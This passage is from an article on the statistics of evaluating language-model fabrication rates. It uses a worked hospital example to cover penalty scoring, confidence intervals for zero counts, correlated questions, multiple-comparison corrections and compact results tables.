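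Interactions also take more data to detect. If the two models' results are equally variable and unrelated, detecting an interaction takes twice as many questions as detecting a single model's effect of the same size. An interaction half that size takes eight times as many.

### Counting the correct answers lost

With retrieval, A's fabrication rate fell from 40% to 10% of all questions. But the number of questions it declined rose from 10 to 110, and its correct answers fell from 110 to 70. Among the questions A answered, the fabrication rate fell from 42% to 22%, a much smaller improvement.

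The penalty scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose puts the gains and losses on one scale. With one point for a correct answer, none for declining and a loss of k points for a fabrication, model A scores 110 − 80k without retrieval and 70 − 20k with it. Retrieval wins if

70 − 20k > 110 − 80k, or k > 2/3

It is therefore worthwhile for A only if the penalty for a fabrication is more than two thirds of the credit for a correct answer. The table gives total scores for several penalties. The second column gives the minimum confidence a model should have before it answers, k/(k + 1).

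| Penalty k | Answer if at least this sure | A, no retrieval | A, retrieval | B, no retrieval | B, retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 110 | 70 | 160 | 166 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 50 | 140 | 162 |
| 4 | 80% | −210 | −10 | 80 | 150 |
| 9 | 90% | −610 | −110 | −20 | 130 |

(Kalai and colleagues pair a confidence of 75% with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

If k is above 3.5, A's score is negative even with retrieval, so the hospital would do better with a system that declined every question. A false code in a patient's record could easily justify a penalty that high. For B, retrieval increased correct answers and reduced fabrications, so it is the better choice whatever the penalty.

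Declining to answer also has a downside. If we subtract m points for each declined question, retrieval is better for A only when k > 2/3 + 5m/3. Setting m = 0.1 raises the break-even penalty from 0.67 to 0.83.

The exact penalty is debatable, so it makes sense to check that the ranking holds over a range. Do Rosario and colleagues did this for their three retrieval products with k at 1, 2, 4 and 9. OpenAI's product came first every time. Gemini's came second until k reached 9, when it scored 0.588 per question and CustomGPT.ai's scored 0.645. That reversal depends on the team's decision to penalise any answer, even a correct one, to a canary, a question whose answer was missing from the documents. Without that rule, Gemini's product would still have been ahead of CustomGPT.ai's at k = 9, by about 0.70 to 0.67.

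### Zero fabrications doesn't mean a rate of zero

Suppose B had fabricated nothing in 200 questions with retrieval. If its true fabrication rate is p, the chance of seeing no fabrications is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 1.5%, so the test can't rule out a rate that high. Other methods of calculating this upper limit give slightly different values.

| Method | Highest plausible rate after 0 in 200 |
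| --- | --- |
| Standard formula, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) | 0% |
| One-sided 95% limit, about 3/n | 1.5% |
| Bayesian interval, all rates equally likely beforehand | 1.8% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval | 1.8% |
| Wilson interval | 1.9% |

The standard formula fails because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate, and at a rate of zero that estimate is also zero. Resampling fails too, because 200 answers without a fabrication can only produce more sets without one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. In their simulations with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

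A rate of 1.9% would mean about 190 false codes in every 10,000 questions. Small counts above zero need the same caution as the perfect scores in the genome-writing study. B's actual result was four fabrications in 200, which gives a standard interval of 0.1% to 3.9% and a Wilson interval of 0.8% to 5.0%.

### Questions that are related

All of these calculations assume that the 200 questions are independent. If they came from 50 patient notes with four questions each, one confusing note could cause several fabrications. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

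1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of questions per note, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a note, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In a comparison of two arms, ρ should measure how similar the differences between the arms are within a note. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the variance rises by a factor of 1.6, so the 200 questions give the same precision as 125 independent ones. The interval for A's reduction widens from 23–37 points to 21–39.

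The effect of related questions can be far larger. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on mathematics problems made from templates. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from one test to another when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

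Resampling whole notes instead of single questions deals with this, provided there are enough notes. With ten templates, Qiu's 95% resampling intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. In a programming test that drew its tasks from two software projects, they did so only 53% of the time. Writing questions about more notes is better than any correction afterwards.

Results from different wordings and repeated runs of one question are also related. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases. The hospital can average the results for each question before analysing them, but it should not count 200 questions in three wordings as 600 questions. Repeated runs reduce random variation, but less than new questions do. In an example by Miller with questions of widely varying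 difficulty, a second run cut the variance by a third, whereas doubling the number of questions would halve it.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its guidance on statistical models, distinguishes performance on the questions in a test from performance on similar questions in general. General performance is more uncertain, so two models can differ clearly on a test without differing clearly on similar questions in general. The hospital's intervals cover general performance. To estimate the rate in everyday work, the hospital should also weight the rate for each kind of question by how often that kind comes up.

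### Many comparisons and few models

If the hospital tested four models in nine arms and compared every arm with the baseline, it would make 32 comparisons. Even if no method had any effect, one or two comparisons would probably look significant at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations of four equally good models, with all six pairs tested. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations.

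The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, m. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. With p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, the first passes (0.004 < 0.017) and the second fails (0.03 > 0.025), so only the first counts as significant. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after.

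Correcting for multiple comparisons can decide a close case. Do Rosario and colleagues found that OpenAI's product scored higher than Gemini's with p = 0.0084, just above the threshold of 0.0083 for six comparisons. The p-value and the threshold are not meaningfully different. The interval for the difference in scores, 0.015 to 0.125 points per question, is more informative than whether the result was significant.

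The correction has to cover every comparison the team made, including any it left out of the paper. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction automatically for comparisons between models. It also helps to name one or two main comparisons in advance and label the rest exploratory. For the hospital, the main comparison might be between retrieval and irrelevant text of the same length, with the difference measured in percentage points.

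Adding questions makes the results for A and B more precise but provides no evidence about other models. If a remedy were equally likely to help or harm any given model, it would help all four models in a test one time in 16. Models from one company may also share training data and methods, so testing four of them can provide less evidence than four independent tests. Mandujano Reyes treats the models as a fixed set, which limits the conclusions to the models tested. With so few models, reporting each one's result is better than reporting an average, and any explanation of the differences, such as model size, is best treated as a hypothesis for another test.

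### A compact table for the report

Miller suggests reporting each difference with its standard error, its interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores. The rheumatology study adds the number of questions on which the two conditions disagreed. For a comparison of remedies, the table also needs correct answers and refusals. The hospital's results would fit in this one:

| 200 questions, same in both arms | Model A | Model B |
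| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct / fabricated / declined, no retrieval | 110 / 80 / 10 | 160 / 20 / 20 |
| Correct / fabricated / declined, retrieval | 70 / 20 / 110 | 166 / 4 / 30 |
| Fabricated only without / only with retrieval | 65 / 5 | 17 / 1 |
| Fabrication rate per question, no retrieval | 40% (33–47) | 10% (7–15) |
| Fabrication rate per question, retrieval | 10% (7–15) | 2% (1–5) |
| Reduction in points | 30 (23–37) | 8 (4–12) |
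| Relative reduction | 75% (62–83) | 80% (49–92) |
| Fabrication rate per answer given, without / with | 42% / 22% | 11% / 2% |
| Retrieval wins if a fabrication costs | More than 2/3 of a correct answer | Any amount |

Brackets give 95% intervals. A note below the table should state the difference between the two reductions, which is 22 points (15 to 29). On these figures, the hospital should install B with retrieval. It gives the most correct answers and the fewest fabrications, so it scores highest whatever the penalty for a fabrication, even though retrieval made a bigger difference to A.
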